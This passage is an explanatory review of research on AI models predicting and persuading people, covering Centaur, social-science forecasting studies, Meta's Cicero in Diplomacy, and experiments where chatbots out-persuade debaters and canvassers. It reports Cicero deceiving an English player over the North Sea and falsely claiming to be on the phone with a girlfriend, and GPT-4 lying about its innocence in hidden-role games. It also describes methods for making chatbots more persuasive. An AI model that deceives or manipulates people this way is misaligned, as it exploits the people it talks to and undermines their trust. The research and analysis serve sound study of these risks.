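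A model can predict behaviour well without working as a mind does, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does only one task, finishing stories about people in experiments. Its predictions could still help a manipulator, but they would be less useful if they failed in situations that nobody had written about.

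*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) makes a more practical criticism, based on three standard tasks in which Centaur made the choices itself. In one, the best-paying option changes partway through. Centaur predicted the next choice better than ordinary Llama, but when each model played alone, Llama's behaviour looked more like the behaviour it was supposed to imitate. In another, people normally explore first and settle on the best option later, but Centaur showed no comparable shift. In the third, a card-sorting task where the rule changes without warning, Centaur kept using outdated rules more often than people do.

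Centaur may have done worse when playing alone because it could no longer rely on a real person's latest choice, as it could when predicting. Similarly, a forecaster who says that tomorrow's weather will be like today's is right fairly often, but using that rule to forecast a whole month in advance would give the same weather every day. A persuader planning a long deception would also lack real reactions to work from, and would have to base each prediction on the one before.

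Centaur's simulations can still be useful for tasks closely related to those it was trained on. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a success on one such task. Centaur probably succeeded partly because each choice was independent of earlier ones and nobody revealed a correct answer. Few conversations meet those conditions. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, it performed worse than GPT.

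### What an intervention will change

Models that are poor at predicting individuals can still be good at predicting the results of experiments. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, for *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026). They gave GPT-4 profiles of imaginary Americans, showed it the message or question that each experimental group had seen, and averaged its answers for each group. The difference between the averages was the predicted effect. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the same team reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects.

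Memory doesn't seem to explain the result, since the correlation stayed high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges, which are a harder standard than a typical person's guess because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

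GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't show this, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Human forecasters also overestimate effects, according to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz. The exaggeration does no harm if a campaign only wants to pick the better of two messages, but a campaign that uses the forecasts to decide whether that message is worth paying for could waste a lot of money.

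These results are compatible with the poor performance of digital twins. Imagine two messages about the city's driving charge, one that raises support by 2 points on average and another by 6, while individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. A model that predicts 2 for everyone who hears the first message and 6 for everyone who hears the second would predict both average effects perfectly, but its predictions would correlate with individual people's actual changes at only 0.1. Averaging over hundreds of participants removes nearly all the variation that makes individuals hard to predict.

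A high correlation across many experiments also includes some easy comparisons, such as between a strong treatment on one subject and a weak one on another. A persuader usually has to choose between similar messages on the same subject. Megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, are closer to that problem. Ashokkumar and colleagues examined 15 megastudies with 606 effects and found lower correlations, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

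Other tests of forecasting vary in how much they prove:

- Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared models with 119 human experts on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, its predecessor.
- Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics, with weaker results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. If most published experiments found what their authors expected, though, always predicting success would also score well.
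- Cui and colleagues, whose work *The AI interviewer* summarises, repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of people. It recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another.

The most recent test avoids several of these problems. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models without internet access the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, and asked for numerical forecasts. She scored each model only on papers that came out after its training data ended. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about one point on an outcome with a standard deviation of 20 points.

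An error of one point is less impressive than it sounds, because many real effects are close to zero. Vivalt therefore compares the forecasts with a simple rule that predicts the average effect from the other papers. The rule has a median error of 0.082, and the model did clearly better. The model's ranges were also a useful guide to its uncertainty, since its forecasts were less accurate when the ranges were wider. No human forecasters answered the same questions, and studies with detailed plans may be unusually easy to forecast. Most of the interventions also had nothing to do with persuasion in conversation.

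Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages in 62 countries. The models matched individual answers nearly as well as ordinary regressions fitted to human data, but their errors on the effects of the messages were about twice as large (roughly 9 percentage points, compared with 4). An error of 9 points is larger than most of the persuasive effects that professionals achieve.

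The laptop shop shows how this is possible. The real figures are 30% without the assistant and 42% with her. A simulation that predicts 40% and 52% is ten points out on both but gets her 12-point effect exactly right. A simulation that predicts 33% and 39% is only three points out on each but puts her effect at 6 points, half its real size. Li and Ji found that prompts that made answers more realistic could make the predicted effects less accurate. With one such prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting how much the messages changed people's actions rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

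All three models had the most trouble predicting actions. One model overstated how closely people's climate actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among real participants but 0.39 in the model's simulated answers, and it rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from values and beliefs to action. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in a message, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern.

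The experts in these studies were good at forecasting experiments, but professional persuaders such as salespeople and consultants may not be. Although the evidence about working professionals is more indirect, Working America's targeting and the unprofitable television advertising suggest that experience and intuition are unreliable guides to what will persuade people. A model could improve on them without extraordinary foresight, and it could rank a thousand slogans in a morning. It could also rank harmful messages. According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model may rank such posts even if it refuses to write them.

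### Whether knowing the person helps

These averages may miss a good salesperson's main skill, which is adapting to the customer. Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of adaptation in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* reports that people debated online with either another person or GPT-4, and that in some debates the opponent received basic details about them, such as age, sex, ethnicity, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time when it had these details, and about as persuasive as they were when it didn't. Human debaters were no more persuasive when they had the same information.

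GPT-4 used the personal details in a fairly obvious way. When it argued for a universal basic income, it emphasised economic growth and the freedom to invest in skills to a middle-aged white Republican man, and a safety net and economic justice to a middle-aged black Democratic woman. Participants recognised the AI in about three out of four cases, and they moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. That might raise GPT-4's overall score, but it doesn't obviously explain why personal details helped. The human debaters were also participants in the study, and someone who adapts sales talks for a living might have made better use of the details.

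The gain from tailoring is probably small in many other settings. Suppose half the voters in the city own a car, and a campaign has two messages. If one message moves owners by 6 points and non-owners by 2, and the other does the reverse, sending each voter the more effective message raises the average effect from 4 points to 6. If the effects are 4.5 and 3.5 instead, tailoring adds only half a point. Political advertisements look more like the second case, since Coppock and colleagues found that Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. Poor prediction reduces the gain further. If the effects are 6 and 2 but the campaign picks the more effective message for only 60% of voters, the average effect is 4.4 points instead of 6.

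Demographic details also reveal little about a person. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have revealed to it which colleague she distrusts and what she is afraid of losing, and research summarised in *The AI interviewer* suggests that models can infer personality traits from ordinary chats. The simulations by Park and colleagues predicted people's answers much better when they used more than demographics. But predicting a person's answers better doesn't necessarily mean persuading her better. A detailed interview might show that a customer cares about battery life without showing that any remark about batteries would change what he buys.

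### Learning from text, without practice

Some sceptics argue that language models should be much better at predicting people than at influencing them. Models learn about people mainly by reading, while a salesperson talks to customers, watches their reactions and finds out whether they buy. Paying enough people to let a model practise on them would be very expensive, and practising on other AI systems may teach it what persuades AI systems rather than people. If this is right, even a very intelligent model could remain socially clumsy.

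The argument is statistically sound. Suppose the shop's records show that customers who hear a long explanation about batteries usually buy the expensive laptop. The explanation may have persuaded them, or perhaps only people who already wanted the laptop stayed to listen. A model trained on the transcripts could predict sales accurately without distinguishing between these possibilities. The simulated climate activists who always act on their beliefs seem to result from a similar failure to separate correlation from causation.

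But text also contains a lot of information about causes, including reports of randomised experiments, sales manuals, and arguments in which someone admits to changing their mind. GPT-4's forecasts of unpublished experiments, and the more recent forecasts Vivalt collected, would be hard to explain if models learned nothing about interventions from text. Records of experiments can also supply some of the missing practice, because the experimenters randomly assigned people to different messages. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that training on individual responses from past experiments improved predictions of new ones.

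Good forecasts could then replace some practice. Suppose a model writes 20 messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, the spread that Coppock and colleagues estimated for campaign advertisements. With perfect forecasts, choosing the best message would gain about 3.7 points over an average one. If the forecasts correlated with the true effects at 0.5, the gain would be about 1.9 points, and at 0.2 it would be about 0.7. Even a gain of 0.7 points equals the advertisements' average effect on voting intentions. But the forecasts might correlate even less with the true effects if the 20 messages were similar, and in a live conversation the model would have to choose again after every reply.

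The sceptics' premise is also becoming less true. Chatbots now hold enormous numbers of conversations, and companies could train them on those in which a user starts out disagreeing and ends with "you've convinced me". Researchers can also reward a model directly for changing people's minds. Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, took another route by predicting the other players' moves and using those predictions when deciding what to tell them.

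## Cicero: negotiating and betraying in the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each in charge of one European power in 1901. The map has 75 regions, including 34 "supply centres", and a player who controls 18 of these wins outright. A turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players, who can discuss anything they like. Then everyone submits their orders at the same time, and players don't have to keep their promises.

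Players find it hard to succeed alone, because a unit usually can't dislodge another of equal strength. Suppose Germany wants to take the North Sea from an English fleet. One German fleet can't do this by itself, but it can if a French fleet supports the attack and nobody supports England. Germany must therefore persuade France to help, predict whether France really will, and keep England from finding out in time to arrange a defence.

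Computers had already beaten strong players at chess, Go and poker, where talking to an opponent has no value. Programs can learn those games by playing against copies of themselves, but this was not enough for Diplomacy, even without conversation. An earlier program trained this way was superhuman in a two-player version, but did badly in games with several people because it had never learned how they expect an ally to behave.

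### How Cicero plans and talks

Meta built Cicero to play the full game against people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, Science, 2022) describes a language model joined to a separate planning program. The language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. It was trained first on internet text and then on 40,408 online games in which people had exchanged nearly 13 million messages.

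Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A model that imitates human play uses the board and Cicero's conversation with each player to estimate how likely a person in that position would be to choose each set of orders. But a model that only imitates people is easy to exploit. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), gives the example of an opponent who writes that they are glad Cicero has agreed to leave Paris. In the training games, people wrote such things only after a real agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even if it never agreed to.

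The planner corrects for this by assuming that players also want to do well. For each player, it looks for the set of probabilities π, covering all the moves the player could make, that maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the player's expected result given what everyone else is likely to do, τ is the imitation model's set of probabilities, and D_KL measures how far π departs from τ. A larger λ keeps π closer to human play. The planner multiplies the imitation model's probability for each move by e^(value/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. It repeats this because each player's best move depends on the predictions for the others.

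Suppose the imitation model gives England a 90% chance of retreating and a 10% chance of attacking, but the planner scores an attack 0.2 higher for England than a retreat. The planner's estimated chance of a retreat is then 88% if λ is 1, 55% if λ is 0.1, and almost zero if λ is 0.01.

The planner also takes into account who has heard what. If Cicero and an ally have privately agreed to attack a third player, the planner predicts that player's moves on the assumption that he doesn't know about the agreement.

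When Cicero chooses its own move, λ is only 0.003, lower than the value it uses for other players, so its past messages affect its own moves less than they affect its predictions of others' moves. Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack, and the imitation model predicts that a person in its place would keep the promise with 90% probability and attack with 1%. If the planner measures value as a share of the final score, Cicero will still attack when doing so raises its expected share by more than about 1.4 percentage points (0.003 × ln 90 ≈ 0.0135).

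The plan then controls what Cicero writes. The planner gives the language model an "intent", a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. The intent combines the moves Cicero currently plans to make with the moves that would help it most, out of those the recipient is reasonably likely to make. If the intent shows Cicero entering Bulgaria with the other player's support, the model might write a message asking for that support. Cicero recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message.

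To train the model to write from intents, the researchers had to label old messages with the moves they referred to. They couldn't rely on the senders' actual moves, since some senders had lied, so they trained the labelling program only on conversations that another model classified as truthful. In 126 test positions, experts found that 93% of the finished model's messages agreed with its plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the intent nor the board.

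Cicero writes several candidate messages and filters them. Sixteen classifiers screen for nonsense. Another filter removes messages that contradict Cicero's intent, and in a test it caught 65% of them. A separate filter estimates how the players would react to a message, and blocks it if the reaction would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. Without this filter, Cicero might tell an opponent which of his territories it was about to attack. The design therefore pushes Cicero to write messages that match its plans, but also to withhold a plan when revealing it would put it at a disadvantage.

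### Results against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league. It averaged 25.8% of the score, and its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta described this as more than double the human average. That is correct but slightly overstates Cicero's advantage, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's success lowered everyone else's. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero averaged about 1.8 times that. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

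The researchers also didn't tell the players that these particular games included a program, although the website told users that it took part in AI research. In a supplement to the article, Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain that in earlier experiments without conversation, some players had tried to identify the program to attack it. No message during the league games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Negotiating turns lasted only five minutes, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

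### The North Sea exchange

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" in a game where dishonesty is common. One of them, Mike Lewis, wrote on social media that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally but sometimes changed its mind. Another, Andrew Goff, wrote on Reddit from the team's account, MetaAI_Official, that Cicero "lied" only by accident.

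Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *AI Deception*. They searched the game transcripts and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar" that had planned some of its deceptions in advance. (Peter Park, the lead author, is not the Park whose team simulated people from interviews.)

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France and, according to The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, people played Germany and England. Cicero discussed with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and the two agreed on an invasion. Cicero then promised to support England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England thought it had France's support. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

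The online essay *We need to talk about Cicero* examines whether a change of mind could excuse these messages. Cicero recalculates its intents after every message, so it might have planned an attack while writing to Germany, switched to defending England, and switched back before writing to Germany again. Each message would then have matched its plan at that moment. The essay accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, because something that reverses its plans every few seconds hardly has intentions at all.

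Park and colleagues reject the excuse because Cicero promised to help England only after planning the attack with Germany. That order is suspicious, but it doesn't prove premeditation, because the transcript doesn't show which move the planner had selected when Cicero wrote to England. A log of the intents could show whether that move was to defend England, as promised, or to attack it. If it was to attack, the promise contradicted the plan and got past a filter that misses about a third of such messages. The filter that estimates other players' reactions probably wouldn't have stopped it either, since England is easier to attack when it feels safe.

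Even if Cicero did replan, that would only mean the promise was honest when Cicero made it. Suppose the shop assistant truthfully tells a customer in the morning that she earns the same on both laptops. At noon the manufacturer offers her £40 for each expensive one she sells, and that afternoon the customer comes back to buy on her advice. She didn't lie to him earlier, but if she says nothing now, he buys the laptop with a false belief that she knows about and profits from. England was in a similar position, and Cicero's last message to Germany even referred to England's false belief. If the test is the effect on the listener, Cicero deceived England whatever it planned when it made the promise.

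*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also classes Cicero as deceptive, defining deception by what a system causes people to accept. It attributes the deception to the game, which penalises players who reveal hostile plans, and notes that the developers did not intend it.

Replanning can't explain one of the other examples. After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was false whatever moves Cicero planned. Intents contain only moves on the board, so the excuse can't have come from the planner. The language model probably produced it because human players write such things. Park and colleagues point out that the lie may still have helped Cicero by making it seem human.

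These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. Park and colleagues looked for striking cases, and a human player's messages might look just as bad after a similar search.

### Persuasion or tactics

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how often Cicero broke its word, and whether it won by persuading people or by moving its pieces well. They began with 180 games in which Cicero played all seven powers, but only three could send messages. In some games the three wrote normally, in others only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games. The most useful kind of conversation gained a player 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

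The researchers then ran 24 games with people from Diplomacy forums, who earned at least $70 a game and knew they would face a program. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero played the other positions. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers logged Cicero's intents. A separate program identified the moves each message suggested or promised. A suggestion counted as persuasion if the recipient followed it and hadn't already planned to. A promise counted as a broken commitment if the sender didn't carry it out, for whatever reason.

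| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had played only as well as the people. Cicero's suggestions persuaded people about half as often as other people's suggestions did, although Cicero and the people each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy, and that people are more persuasive and more deceptive than Cicero.

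The finding about strategy is better supported than the one about deception. When the researchers checked the program that detected broken commitments, only about half of the cases it flagged were real. If that proportion was the same for all senders, the table's rates are based on about 27 real cases of Cicero breaking a commitment to a person and 18 of people breaking commitments to each other. The program also missed promises of a general alliance, which are among the most important promises a player can break.

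The persuasion figures had no control group, so they probably include some moves that would have happened anyway. Cicero was also at a disadvantage because its opponents knew that a program was playing and may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine. They got better at recognising it during the game, with their average score for identifying it rising from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Meta claimed that players in the 2022 league, who didn't know a program was playing, often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people.

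People also misjudged which messages were honest. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although Cicero appears to have broken fewer commitments. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, only five were lies the sender had admitted to the researchers. They also lied more often to Cicero (about 5% of messages) than to one another (2%).

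These results show that a system can win at negotiation while persuading people less well than they persuade each other, which supports the weak version of the claim about AI influence. Cicero made up for its modest persuasiveness with better planning, in a game with a small board and fixed rules, where it could estimate the value of each move. The results don't show that Cicero would have beaten people if it couldn't send messages, because it could talk in all 24 games. The games among seven copies of Cicero don't show this either, because people might refuse to ally with a player who never answers.

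### Diplomacy and hidden-role games since Cicero

Cicero depended on a large archive of human games and a planner built only for Diplomacy, and later projects have tried to reduce these requirements. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) mentions two of them: Richelieu, which improves by playing against itself, and DipLLM, which needs only a little extra training. The paper also introduces software that lets any language model play the full game, including the conversations. Researchers can use it to compare models cheaply by having them play one another, but these games don't measure how well a model persuades people.

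*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models with people by sorting their messages into tactics. One tactic is reasoning, which includes justifying a past or future move. This comparison can show whether a model negotiates in a human style, but determining whether the arguments work would require records of what the listeners planned beforehand, like those Wongkamjan and colleagues collected.

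Hidden-role games test concealment more directly. In games such as Avalon and Mafia, some players secretly belong to the opposing side, and they usually lose if the others identify them. Park and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Aidan O'Gara, one of the survey's authors, in which GPT-4 "killed" other players and then convinced the survivors, which were also language models, that it was innocent. *Democratizing Diplomacy* cites a 2024 set of strategy games in which no model matched human players and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play, but those models are now several generations old.

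Success against other models may be a poor guide to success against people. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, the same human players persuaded other people 21.1% of the time but persuaded Cicero only 8.6%. Cicero checked each proposal against its own estimate of the move's value, while people may also agree because they like an ally or owe them a favour. A model that practises only on listeners like Cicero would have little chance to learn to use those motives.

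## Chatbots against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Cicero could make up for modest persuasion by planning its moves well. A chatbot that tries to change someone's mind about a policy has only its words, so researchers can measure its persuasive skill more directly. Early tests of this kind mostly found chatbots and people about equally persuasive.

### Early contests

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 against eight American political consultants in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. The consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, for and against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. GPT-4 wrote messages to much the same instructions. The researchers recruited 4,955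 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. Most read messages from one kind of author before giving their opinions, and a control group read nothing.

GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3.0 percentage points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. Nearly all of the advantage came from messages on the right-wing side. On the left-wing side, GPT-4 did about as well as the eight consultants, who were all Democrats and presumably believed what they wrote there. The consultants' right-wing messages were no shorter than their left-wing ones, so they don't seem to have tried less hard, but people may be worse at arguing for things they reject. Consultants may also be more used to writing slogans and speeches than single paragraphs, and they often work in teams for weeks. GPT-4 gained no significant advantage overall from adopting the language of the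 reader's own party.

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the time, and its average score placed it sixth out of 21. It scored higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was. The raters' own views tended to move towards the side they thought had won, although a debater can win without changing anyone's opinion.

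*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with people, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is less than half a point if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and it was not statistically significant. Results varied a lot between studies, so models and people may not be equally persuasive in every setting. According to Hölbling and colleagues, the choice of model, the subject and the format together explained 82% of this variation. But they had only 12 estimates, and with so few, several factors together can appear to explain much of the variation by chance.

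The search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 estimates were for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven were for single messages rather than conversations. The average therefore describes a weaker generation of models, which often had no chance to answer objections.

### Five classes of human persuader

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes a harder test, with newer models and human opponents who had money at stake. Kobi Hackenburg, who had also co-led the study of political consultants, led a team mainly from Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

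Three of the experiments measured opinions. Each participant rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. Software then randomly connected them to a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o for a non-political chat. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person. Persuasive conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. The AI persuaders were six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

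The human persuaders fell into five classes. The random laypeople were ordinary members of an online survey panel. To find the selected laypeople, the researchers ran a knockout tournament in which 1,154 panel members held 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions they could argue most persuasively, and everyone else argued for those positions. Some of the debaters later returned for coaching. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

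| Persuaders | Pay per hour | Preparation | Effect over control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
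| 43 coached elite debaters | £30 | About 16 hours of paid preparation and 7 hours of practice in total, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The best four persuaders in every class except the random laypeople also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged between £8 and £10 and grew as their effect approached the AI's. These incentives address a common complaint about earlier studies, that the human persuaders had no reason to try.

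The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, and its lead over every class of human persuader was well outside the margin of error. Its smallest lead in the pooled analysis, over the elite debaters, had a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points. The AI was ahead on all ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It did especially well with people who started out opposed. Of these, 48% supported the position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the class of persuader.

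The setting probably accounts for part of these large effects. Random laypeople with no preparation moved opinions by 4.7 points, several times as much as the average presidential campaign advertisement. They are unlikely to have been better persuaders than campaign professionals, but participants were paid to discuss a policy for 15 minutes, and few voters give a campaign that much attention. The comparison between AI and people is more informative than the size of either effect, because both persuaded participants under the same conditions.

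The fundraisers' long experience of canvassing also seems to have helped them little, since they did about as well as the tournament winners. Experience had made little difference to the canvassers in Miami either. But the fundraisers were working in an unfamiliar medium, where people could not see or hear them, so this is not a fair measure of how well they persuade people on a doorstep.

Individual persuaders within each class hardly differed, with an estimated typical spread of only 0.7 points in their true effects. The researchers made 318 individual estimates, counting the coached debaters twice, and the highest was 9.9 points, four below the AI's average. They adjusted these estimates towards the class average because many persuaders held only about ten conversations each. Even without that adjustment, only three people appeared to beat the AI by a statistically significant margin,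 when chance alone would produce about 16. A sample of 275 people can still miss a very rare talent.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Forty-three debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool meant to close the gap with the AI. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They became a little more like the AI: their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could easily be chance.

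Measured within each experiment, the gap between the debaters and the AI shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 afterwards. The table shows a lead of 4.6 points rather than 6.0 because its analysis averages the AI's results over three experiments.

Restricting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In a separate condition, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages close to the debaters' length. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

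When limited to human speed and length, the best available models argued about as well as a well-prepared champion debater. This counts against the strong version of the claim about AI influence, which roughly requires that AI has found unusually persuasive wording. But real chatbots don't need to operate under those limits. The weak version supposes ordinary professional skill combined with a machine's advantages, and the unrestricted AI had both in text conversations.

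The test changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. The chat software also handicapped the human persuaders somewhat, because they could not paste in prepared text (a rule meant to stop them using AI) or start typing until the other person had replied. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers might close part of the gap.

### Thirty-seven claims in a conversation

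The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37, and the slowed AI about 12. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, but that was only 1.6 extra claims, which implies they went from about three to between four and five.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and predicted it better than word count did. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. They scored the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the unrestricted one on argument strength and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.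 Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts in most of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

More claims persuade better, perhaps because each one adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

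The failure of coaching is consistent with the account. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 made it 4.2 points less persuasive. If the same proportional change has the same effect for a human persuader, the debaters' extra claims should have added about 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error of the 1.0 they gained. The slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters despite making more than twice as many claims, which is harder to explain. Either the debaters' individual claims or the rest of what they wrote must have been more persuasive than the AI's. Claim density therefore explains most of the AI's advantage in these experiments, but probably not everything that makes a persuader effective.

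### What makes a model more persuasive

The instruction to rely on facts came from an earlier and much larger set of experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The models received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. So did instructions to use deep canvassing, a style of conversation like the one that worked in Miami, at least when these models tried it.

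Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. At that rate, the unrestricted AI's 25 extra claims would have given it a 7.5-point advantage over the slowed one, but the later experiment found a 4.2-point advantage. The models and subjects were different, but the comparison suggests that extra claims bring diminishing returns.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict how much each possible reply would persuade the listener. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of openly released Llama models by 2.3 points, from a base of 7.3, and made a small Llama model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models only to imitate the most successful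 conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive.

Here, prediction directly made the system more persuasive without requiring a deep understanding of any one listener. The most advanced commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the second model had little to choose from. Giving the models personal information about the listener added only about 0.4 points, so tailoring mattered less than in the debates where GPT-4 was given its opponents' age, sex and politics.

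Size alone also brought modest gains, with ten times as much computing power in training associated with an extra 1.6 points across all the models. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed how it trained the model after the initial stage. A developer could therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive without making it larger, perhaps unintentionally. The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions, training and personal information would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

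### True claims and false ones

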